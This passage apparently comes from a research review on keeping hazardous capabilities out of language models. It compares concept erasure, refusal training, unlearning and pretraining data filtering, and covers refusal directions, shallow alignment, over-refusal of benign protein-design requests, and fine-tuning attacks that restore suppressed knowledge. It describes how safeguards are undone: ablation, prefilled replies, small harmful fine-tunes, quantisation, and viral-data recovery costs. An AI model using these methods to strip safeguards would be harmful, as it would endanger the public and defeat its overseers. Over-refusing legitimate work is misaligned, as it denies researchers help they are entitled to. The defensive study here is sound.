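Even perfect independence may not protect against an attacker who has other information, as He and colleagues describe with the same three bits. Suppose the activations contain only b. Then b is independent of z, so no one can learn anything about z from b alone. But an attacker who already knows a can combine it with b and get z exactly.

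They prove that something similar is unavoidable whenever the concept is associated with a task that the representation must still support. In their medical example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so if the representation still reveals the diagnosis, tube patients as a group would tend to look ill. But linear guardedness requires patients with and without tubes to have the same average representation. To offset the difference due to diagnosis, the two groups must differ on average within at least one diagnosis, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to help infer who has a tube.

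After LEACE, a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. An attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.771 on new patients, down from 0.870 before erasure. A linear reader's score on the permitted task also fell, from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues therefore propose erasing the concept separately within each diagnosis. This brought the permitted-task score back up to 0.865 but left the attacker at 0.767, so it improved usefulness but not protection. In a language model, whatever the user already knows and puts into the prompt can serve the same purpose as the diagnosis.

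| Method | Readers that the guarantee covers | What must hold | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | All linear readers | Labels for the concept; exact only on the data used for fitting | Gender in BERT; parts of speech in models of up to 30 billion parameters |
| Separate erasure for each task label (He and colleagues) | All linear readers within each task group | Labels for both the concept and the task; exact only on the data used for fitting | Faces and chest X-rays |
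| Encoder and decoder (Simai and colleagues) | All readers | Remaining content independent of the concept; training reaches exact independence | Gender, race and toxicity in language-model representations |
| RMU | None | No theorem | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions |
| Circuit breaking | None | No theorem | Harmful requests under attack |

No one has demonstrated any of the three guarantees on hazardous knowledge in a large language model, and more computing power alone wouldn't make that possible. All three need a label that varies between inputs, as gender does between biographies. A founding year can serve as a label because it differs between organisations. It is hard to turn a laboratory procedure into one, because a procedure is a body of connected facts and skills, not an attribute that each text has or lacks. A developer could label texts as hazardous or harmless and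 erase that distinction, but the model would then have trouble recognising questions about weapons, which could weaken its refusals, and the erasure wouldn't target its knowledge of weapons.

The assumption that the concept is independent of the content worth keeping also fits poorly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* cites a measurement of the vocabulary shared between the WMDP forget sets and retain sets from the same fields. The overlap was 20.8 per cent of single words in biology and 27.5 per cent in cybersecurity. When Simai and colleagues simulated content that depended on the concept, their method still hid the concept but preserved less of that content as the dependence grew stronger. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to reduce such losses by separating an unwanted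 concept from the task before erasing it. On their benchmarks, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage, but it still requires a label for every concept involved.

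## The case for training the model not to use what it knows

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that the virology behind vaccines can also help a person synthesise a pathogen. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both need to know how a virus infects cells, for example. A developer who deletes or scrambles that knowledge takes it away from both. A model that keeps it can help the researcher and decline to help the attacker, judging by the purpose they give and how much practical detail they ask for.

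Knowing the subject may also help a model recognise a dangerous request. Siddiqui and colleagues cite an argument that a model trained without any examples of an unwanted capability forms poor representations of it, which makes the capability harder to control later. The evidence for this is mixed. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to decline health questions better than an unfiltered one did, but it struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. A developer who wants to allow vaccine work and block weapons work needs a model that can make that kind of distinction.

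Refusal can also cover harms that a list of documents can't define. Writing a convincing threat takes only ordinary language skills, and breaking into a computer takes much the same skill as securing one. Often the harm depends on what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI policy under which a model should decline to help a user who says they want to blow up a building, even with general information it would give anyone else.

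Developers can revise such rules fairly quickly. OpenAI's earlier policy had models refuse anything that looked like a request for instructions in wrongdoing. The newer policy forbids answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work. OpenAI could make this change in post-training. If it had filtered crime out of the pretraining data, the model would first have had to learn the subject.

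### How developers train refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. The model has to generalise from these examples to new requests, and it may generalise too far and refuse harmless ones.

Preference optimisation uses comparisons instead. People, or another model, judge which of two replies to the same request is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the technique that NPO adapts for unlearning, does without the reward model. For each reply, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability before this training began. If r⁺ belongs to the preferred reply, here a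 refusal, and r⁻ to the harmful answer, the loss is

Loss_DPO = log(1 + (r⁻/r⁺)^β),

where β controls how sharply the loss responds to the ratio. Training lowers the loss by making the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. The model can achieve this without losing any of the facts that the harmful answer would use, and Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that preference training at best suppresses a behaviour.

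A newer approach trains the model to reason about a written policy. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment and used it for the reasoning models o1 and o3. As Yuan and colleagues explain, the developer first adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult the policy before answering. A second model, also given the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the original prompt without the policy, using the recorded reasoning and answer as the target, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for complying or refusing correctly.

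This training still left o3 sensitive to wording. The model gave a full answer to a terse technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. Yuan and colleagues blame the focus on the user's apparent intent. Their alternative, safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

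Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for a hazardous procedure. The full procedure might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation without the operational steps might score 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in post-training research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

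Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The two were equally safe on 620 prompts related to biological risk, but when answers were safe, those from the version trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. On a broader set of prompts from real ChatGPT use, that version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. Because these prompts came from real use, they are weak evidence of how well the training would resist a determined attacker.

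They also compared two released models. Of the answers on biological risk that a grader judged unsafe, 42.7 per cent of o3's and 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's posed moderate or high harm. The models differ in much more than their safety training, so safe completions may account for only part of the difference.

### The cost in wrongly refused requests

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) measured how often 19 models available in May 2026 refused biological research requests. It used 141 protein-design prompts in groups of three. Each group sets the same kind of task for a human protein with no biosecurity flags ("benign"), a protein from a dangerous pathogen ("borderline"), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens ("dual-use").

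The models refused between 0.6 and 94.9 per cent of the prompts, with Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refusing the most. A third of the prompts were benign, so even if every prompt it answered was benign, it must have refused more than four fifths of the benign ones. Across all models, 30.2 per cent of responses were refusals, and another 15.8 per cent left out substantial parts of the answer.

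A refusal rate alone can't show how well a model separates harmless from risky work. Weidener and colleagues therefore also calculate

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts.

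The score counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable. One of these prompts asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, and such a protein could be the starting point for a treatment. Some refusals may also have little to do with how the developer trained the model. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the whole service that users access, which can include filters separate from the model.

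Low refusal rates can also be a problem. Three of the models refused only about 1 per cent of the time on 15 further prompts that asked for help in optimising something harmful and gave no legitimate purpose.

Over-refusal is at least easier to repair than lost knowledge. A model that wrongly refuses still has the answer, so the developer can retrain it to respond or can relax the rules for vetted users. When Ko and colleagues tried to fill the gaps left by unlearning, some of the harmful answers also came back.

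### What the training changes inside the model

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning in small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. In one experiment they trained a model to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. Every string in the fine-tuning data had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one. For a string x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the original ability and g, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper", adds one.

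Two tests supported this explanation. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations, and the original ability began to return after Jain and colleagues removed just 5 to 15 neurons. The result held most clearly when they fine-tuned with small training steps, and some of the original ability deteriorated with larger ones.

They found a similar pattern in language models that write children's stories. A model fine-tuned to eliminate plot twists put them in 12 per cent of its stories, the same share as a model that had never trained on twists. After both trained for 30 steps on stories with twists, the first used them in 56 per cent of its stories and the second in 31 per cent. Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, but the training loss also fell much faster in models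 that had once been able to write twists.

Preference training can have the same effect. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) cites a study of toxic language in which DPO left the vectors that promote toxic words largely intact. Many small changes elsewhere in the network steered the activations around them.

The most direct evidence on facts comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Atil and colleagues build on in designing their unlearning methods. Du and colleagues gave a model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded which copies made the model more likely to call the false statement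 true. This produced a map of where the model holds the fact. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to 0.998.

The maps are coarse because Du and colleagues set the lower half of the values to zero and sorted the rest into ten levels. The facts were also harmless, such as the locations of cities, and nobody had trained the model to withhold them. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary post-training leaves facts where they were, but not whether this also holds for a subject the model has learned to refuse.

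*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested models on questions from the WMDP benchmark. The models correctly answered many of them in multiple-choice form but refused the same questions without the answer options. The knowledge was evidently available to the models, and the format of the question determined whether they refused.

### Refusal occupies a small part of activation space

Post-training changes how a model represents refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gave them a direction in activation space. When they removed this direction from the activations, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests.

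Du and colleagues repeated the test on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent. Removing the direction they had found in the model before post-training left the rate at 95 per cent. The earlier model already refused 21 per cent of harmful requests, so post-training evidently did more than strengthen the existing mechanism.

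Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises findings that whole families of directions can control refusal, and that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. An attack can therefore stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

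That last result is somewhat encouraging for non-use, because a monitor could still use the model's knowledge of the subject as a warning. But anyone who can edit the activations can easily target a compact refusal mechanism.

### Refusal is concentrated in the first few words

Refusal training also affects the start of a reply much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the same harmful answers to chat models and the pretrained models they came from, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

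The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of the model's safety comes from these openings. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The pretrained model had already learned from ordinary text that the requested help rarely follows a refusal.

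Qi and colleagues explain why training tends to stop there. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the beginning, so the model is never trained to change course halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so it receives hardly any penalty for what it would write next.

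Developers can train for this case by adding examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues did this, and the resulting model better withstood several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from preference training in stages. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this measure averaged 9.0 for staged training and 3.3 for standard DPO.

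The model also has the information it would need to stop even late in a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's internal signal of harm gets stronger as the reply continues. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and much weaker in the tokens of the reply itself.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimate how much danger refusal training holds back. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. No public test measures this directly, so they approximate it:

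effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance increases when somebody removes the safeguards.

For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy in biology was 0.85 and compliance was 0.03, which gives 0.85 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03. Fine-tuning on 51 examples of compliance with harmful requests left accuracy unchanged and raised compliance to 0.80, so the product rose to 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The gap is about 0.65. The same calculation for the other Llama 3 models gives:

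| Parameters | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Effective capability, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

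The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. It dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18 per cent of dangerous requests. Among the fine-tuned models, a little over half of the rise in capability from smallest to largest comes from greater knowledge, and the rest comes from higher compliance.

In the Qwen 2.5 family the gap grows for a different reason: the smallest model had little refusal for fine-tuning to remove. It complied with 74 per cent of dangerous requests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning lowered that share. The larger Qwen models initially refused about four requests in five.

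The product's growth deserves more trust than its level. A model that knew no biology could reach an accuracy of 0.46 with the longest-answer trick that O'Brien and colleagues found. At a compliance rate of 0.80, it would score 0.37, more than the smallest Llama model did after fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues add that the product may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP. But accuracy barely changed while compliance rose enormously, and this finding, the most important one for non-use, doesn't depend on the product. A safety test of the original model would therefore reveal very little about what other people could do with its weights.

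### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating the restriction of dangerous capabilities as part of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, since a reply that is appropriate in a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. The researchers define capability control as setting limits that hold in every context. For example, a model should never give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user offers.

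They consider the objection that a perfectly aligned model would need no such limits, and reply that a backstop is needed for when alignment fails. Another objection is that hazardous knowledge is too entangled with other knowledge to remove cleanly. They concede that removal is difficult, but argue that making the capability harder to recover would still stop most realistic attackers.

Defenders of refusal can accept the hard limits and still prefer to keep the knowledge. Safe-completion training already penalises operational detail in the answer, even if the request sounds innocent. A company that hosts its own model can also add classifiers that screen prompts and replies, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. An attacker then has to get past all of these safeguards. If refusal failed against 4 per cent of attacks and a classifier missed 5 per cent, 0.2 per cent would get past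 both, provided the failures were independent. They may not be, because the same disguise can fool both.

Siddiqui and colleagues count such guardrails as one of three layers of capability control, alongside the choice of training data and changes to the model. They consider guardrails the best defence when a model pieces together a harmful answer from harmless knowledge, which deleting the dangerous facts might not prevent. They therefore disagree with defenders of refusal mainly about whether to rely on refusal and guardrails alone. Classifiers make mistakes too, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out. For those models, Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence.

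## How much fine-tuning brings the capability back

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that controlling the training data is the most robust defence for open-weight models. If they are right, attackers should need far more training to get past it than to get past refusals or unlearning. Researchers test this with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training to restore a suppressed capability. The amount a safeguard withstands is a measure of its tamper resistance.

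Published results differ widely, probably in large part because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 305 million tokens of text on the missing biology, and the models still did worse than an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical text to bring a filtered model level with its unfiltered counterpart.

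### What researchers count

A training step is one update of the weights, and researchers choose how much text goes into it. Shilov and colleagues used about 260,000 tokens of the target subject per step, plus the same amount of other text, whereas Glarou and Jaggi used 40,960 tokens. Shilov and colleagues' RMU model lasted 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of the target subject. Glarou and Jaggi's largest DETER model lasted about 51 steps, or 2.09 million tokens. The two methods therefore look about equally resistant when measured in steps, but RMU looks six times as resistant when measured in tokens. Yet when Glarou and Jaggi compared the two directly, DETER withstood fourteen times as much fine-tuning as RMU.

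Tokens measure how much text an attacker needs. The computation also depends on the size of the model, and a common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Multiplying the computing time by the rent of a processor turns this into dollars. Such estimates usually leave out the cost of finding the text and hiring somebody who can run the training.

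Some researchers instead measure the fine-tuning as a share of the original training. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The amount of fine-tuning that undid DETER rose from 0.39 million tokens at 113 million parameters to 2.09 million at 1.03 billion. As a share of pretraining, it fell from 0.017 to 0.010 per cent, although they also used weaker suppression in the largest model. Whether DETER's resistance grows with scale therefore depends on which of the two measures is used.

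Researchers also disagree about when a capability has come back. Some count it as recovered when the model's loss (its prediction error) on text about the subject is as low as that of an unfiltered model of the same size. Loss falls smoothly and works for small models, but a model can also lower it by learning the style of the text. Others use accuracy on test questions, which is closer to what worries developers, but small models may score near chance even with nothing removed. O'Brien and colleagues call a filter tamper-resistant if the attacked model's WMDP score stays below the unfiltered model's, so a filter can pass even if the model has regained much of what it lacked.

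### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

Refusal training is the easiest to undo. Dombrowski and colleagues undid most of it in the largest Llama 3.1 model with 51 examples. So few were enough because they only had to change whether the model would answer.

Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking without any examples of the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in the same way as in their adversarial attacks. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their performance on the biology questions. So did models with an additional defence, latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model to withstand this. The filtered models' scores did not change.

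Fine-tuning can bring the capability back by accident. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and a company that did this to a circuit-broken model could remove the safeguard without knowing it was there.

Compression is another harmless change that could in principle bring the capability back. People often round a model's weights to a coarser scale so it can run on cheaper hardware. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01, for example, an original weight of 0.0312 and its unlearned value of 0.0334 both become 0.03. Rounding can therefore undo an unlearning method that relies on many changes this small. A filtered model doesn't have this weakness, because it has no earlier weights that held the knowledge.

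*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025) introduces TAR, a method meant to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they recover less of the capability. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). According to Glarou and Jaggi's summary, they found that stronger fine-tuning set-ups can substantially reduce the durability reported in earlier work.

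O'Brien and colleagues cite this re-evaluation and one by Che and colleagues as evidence that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own comparison because it is delicate and takes a lot of compute to run. Developers can only train against the attacks they simulate, so an attacker can try other settings until one works. The same problem affects every figure for tamper resistance, including those for filtering, because researchers can only measure how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstood under the attacks they tried. A better attack may need less.

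### Filtered models under attack

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data well suited to the attack, the WMDP biology forget set, which comes from the same body of papers as the benchmark's questions. They made two passes through it, which took about 10,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice by changing all the weights and twice by training a small adapter.

All the models improved on the biology questions. The circuit-broken models reached the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the training, but O'Brien and colleagues found the filtered ones "still noticeably worse" at the end. They conclude that filtering is more than ten times as resistant as the best post-training safeguards, and they know of no earlier attack on models with over a billion parameters that used as many steps. However, the attack used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of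 the 550 billion used in pretraining.

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their 254-million-parameter models on equal amounts of biology and other text from Wikipedia until a model predicted biology articles as well as the unfiltered model, which had been trained on everything. The unfiltered model had learned from about 137 million tokens of biology, 3.7 per cent of its 3.7 billion training tokens.

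| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Compared with the biology in the unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

To regain the capability, the filtered models needed fine-tuning on well over half as much biology text as the unfiltered model was trained on, since they were learning the subject almost from the beginning. The RMU model needed only a fraction of that amount.

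SGTM resisted relearning as well as the strict filter did, and better for the first 150 steps. But it made the model slightly worse at everything else, so Shilov and colleagues checked whether general weakness could explain the slow relearning. They ran the same attack on filtered models from earlier in training, when those models were equally weak on general text. In the later stages of the attack, the SGTM model relearned biology about as fast as the weakly filtered one. SGTM's small lead over weak filtering in the table may therefore be partly due to the model's general weakness.

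Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage for filtering. In their tests on medicine, it was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

Roland and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed budget of 512 text sequences, about 0.5 million tokens, and recorded the attacker's best result. In their 800-million-parameter models, fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden subject. GRAM resisted fine-tuning much better, about as well as filtering did. The budget represents a limited attacker, and they expect that much more text or computation would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

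Resistance also grew as the models went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, partly because the fine-tuning budget was fixed at 0.5 million tokens. If the sensitive text was divided equally among the four subjects, that budget would be about a fifth of what the smallest unfiltered model had read on each subject, but only about 0.2 per cent of what the largest had read. An attacker could use more text to restore the capability in a larger model.

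### A filter that gives way in three steps

Glarou and Jaggi's results are much less flattering to filtering. Their attacker fine-tuned on biomedical papers from PubMed until the model predicted other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They searched for the training settings that reached this point fastest for each model. The results for their largest model, which they had pretrained on about 20.6 billion tokens, were:

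| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Share of pretraining | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.0011% | 2.2 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 20.4 |

The attacker trained on a hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of a novel, in two or three steps. The factor of 20 for DETER is therefore imprecise, since one step more or fewer for the filtered model would change it considerably. DETER's lead over filtering is still clear, and was threefold even in the smallest model. RMU's small lead over document filtering doesn't mean that unlearning is the better method, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered.

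Suppression during pretraining was much harder to undo than suppression afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining a 521-million-parameter model, with a penalty to protect other abilities. That model needed 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered one to regain the capability, compared with 13.5 times for DETER.

### Why the results for filtering differ so much

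Several differences between the experiments could explain why filtering looks durable in one and fragile in another.

| Filtered model | Subject removed | Text used in the attack | Test of recovery | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology | Papers from the benchmark's own sources | Questions | More than 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million (weak filter) | Biology | Wikipedia | Loss on Wikipedia | 85 million |
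| Glarou and Jaggi, 224 million | Medicine | PubMed | Loss on PubMed | 0.12 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | Medicine | PubMed | Loss on PubMed | 0.10 million |

Model size is not the main reason the amount of fine-tuning needed varies so much. Shilov and colleagues' model is almost the same size as Glarou and Jaggi's second-smallest, yet one needed about 700 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the other to regain the capability. Among Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, a ninefold increase in size made hardly any difference.

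The choice between loss and question accuracy can't explain everything either, since Shilov and colleagues also used loss, but it does change what the figure of 0.10 million tokens means. Glarou and Jaggi tested three of their smaller filtered models on medical questions as soon as each could predict PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model. None had improved on the questions. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on them was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack and 1.54 above it afterwards.

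The most likely explanation is that the filtered billion-parameter model had little to catch up on. Before the attack, its loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 4.05 for RMU and 8.04 for DETER. Glarou and Jaggi had trained all their models on educational web pages, so fine-tuning on PubMed papers also teaches the attacked model how scientists structure a paper, report statistics and cite one another, which the unfiltered model isn't taught. Learning those conventions may be enough on its own to close a small gap.

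Shilov and colleagues' attacker couldn't benefit in this way. The removed articles, the attack text and the test text all came from Wikipedia, and every model had already learned the style of Wikipedia articles, so catching up meant learning biology. Roland and colleagues' experiment also fits this explanation, because their unfiltered model had trained on the sources they used in the attack. Their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 0.5 million tokens, five times as many as Glarou and Jaggi had needed.

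The amount of fine-tuning needed may also depend on the subject. Medicine is harder to filter out than a narrow set of facts because it turns up in news, advice columns and general science. But biology is just as broad, and Shilov and colleagues' attacker needed 85 million tokens to restore it. By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, those models were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered ones.

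Attack strength is harder to rule out. Glarou and Jaggi looked for the fastest settings for each model. O'Brien and colleagues report one set of training settings for all of their models, and although they tried to make their attacks as strong as they could, they acknowledge that others might succeed with less fine-tuning. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also affects the figures. When Glarou and Jaggi used a different optimiser for both pretraining and the attack, their smallest filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens instead of 0.13 million.

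Nobody has applied both tests of recovery to the same large model, so this explanation remains an inference. If it is right, 0.10 million tokens is a poor estimate of the fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge to a filtered model. DETER's advantage over filtering is also smaller on medical questions than the factor of 13.5 suggests. When the 521-million-parameter DETER model caught up on PubMed text, its loss on the questions was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.54 for the filtered model.

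### Protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete experiment on undoing a filter, reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than on text. Such models learn by predicting hidden amino acids. They can help biologists judge which mutations a protein tolerates, but they could also help somebody design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and the main safeguard is filtering viral data out of the training set.

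Maiwald and colleagues trained models of a widely used design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens, once with all the data and again with filters of different breadth. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the sequences. The narrowest, which they did not use at 3 billion parameters, removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.1 per cent of the sequences.

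Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was stronger in larger models, because unfiltered models gained more from being large. Maiwald and colleagues compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect match. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with a filter that removed all viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by 0.23 with or without the filter.

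Most of the damage was to performance on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered models predicted best. For the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the loss in sequence prediction among the families with enough test sequences. Predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

To test how easily an attacker could undo the filtering, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the unfiltered models had been trained on. They counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Because they tested the models only at intervals, each result is a range. They give the computation in exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ operations) and assume that an H100 processor costs $4 an hour and runs at 34 per cent of its top speed. The table uses these assumptions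 for every model size and covers the group of viral proteins that took the most computation to recover at 650 million parameters.

| Parameters | Computation to recover sequence prediction | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

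Mutation predictions were cheaper to restore, at roughly $16 to $23 for the largest model. Predictions for the more worrying groups of viruses also recovered sooner. At 650 million parameters, restoring predictions for pathogens on official control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. Predictions for influenza A and the other human viruses had recovered by the first test, at a cost of no more than $2.

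Larger models needed more fine-tuning data to recover the filtered capability, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They had expected larger models to need less data, since these learn more from each step, but filtering also sets larger models back further, which outweighed that advantage.

The figures support this better for the smaller models. From 150 to 650 million parameters, the computation needed for recovery rose at least ninefold while the model grew about fourfold, so recovery must have taken more sequences too. From 650 million to 3 billion, the computation rose by a factor of between 3 and 6. The larger model needs 4.1 times as much computation per token, which might account for the whole increase. The result for each size also comes from a single pretraining run.

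The recovery appears to have been genuine. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest models further on laboratory measurements and tested them on viral proteins they had not trained on. The recovered model came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's correlation, while the filtered model was 0.063 below it. The attack made the model slightly worse on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on those proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, compared with the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that the attack closed on viral proteins.

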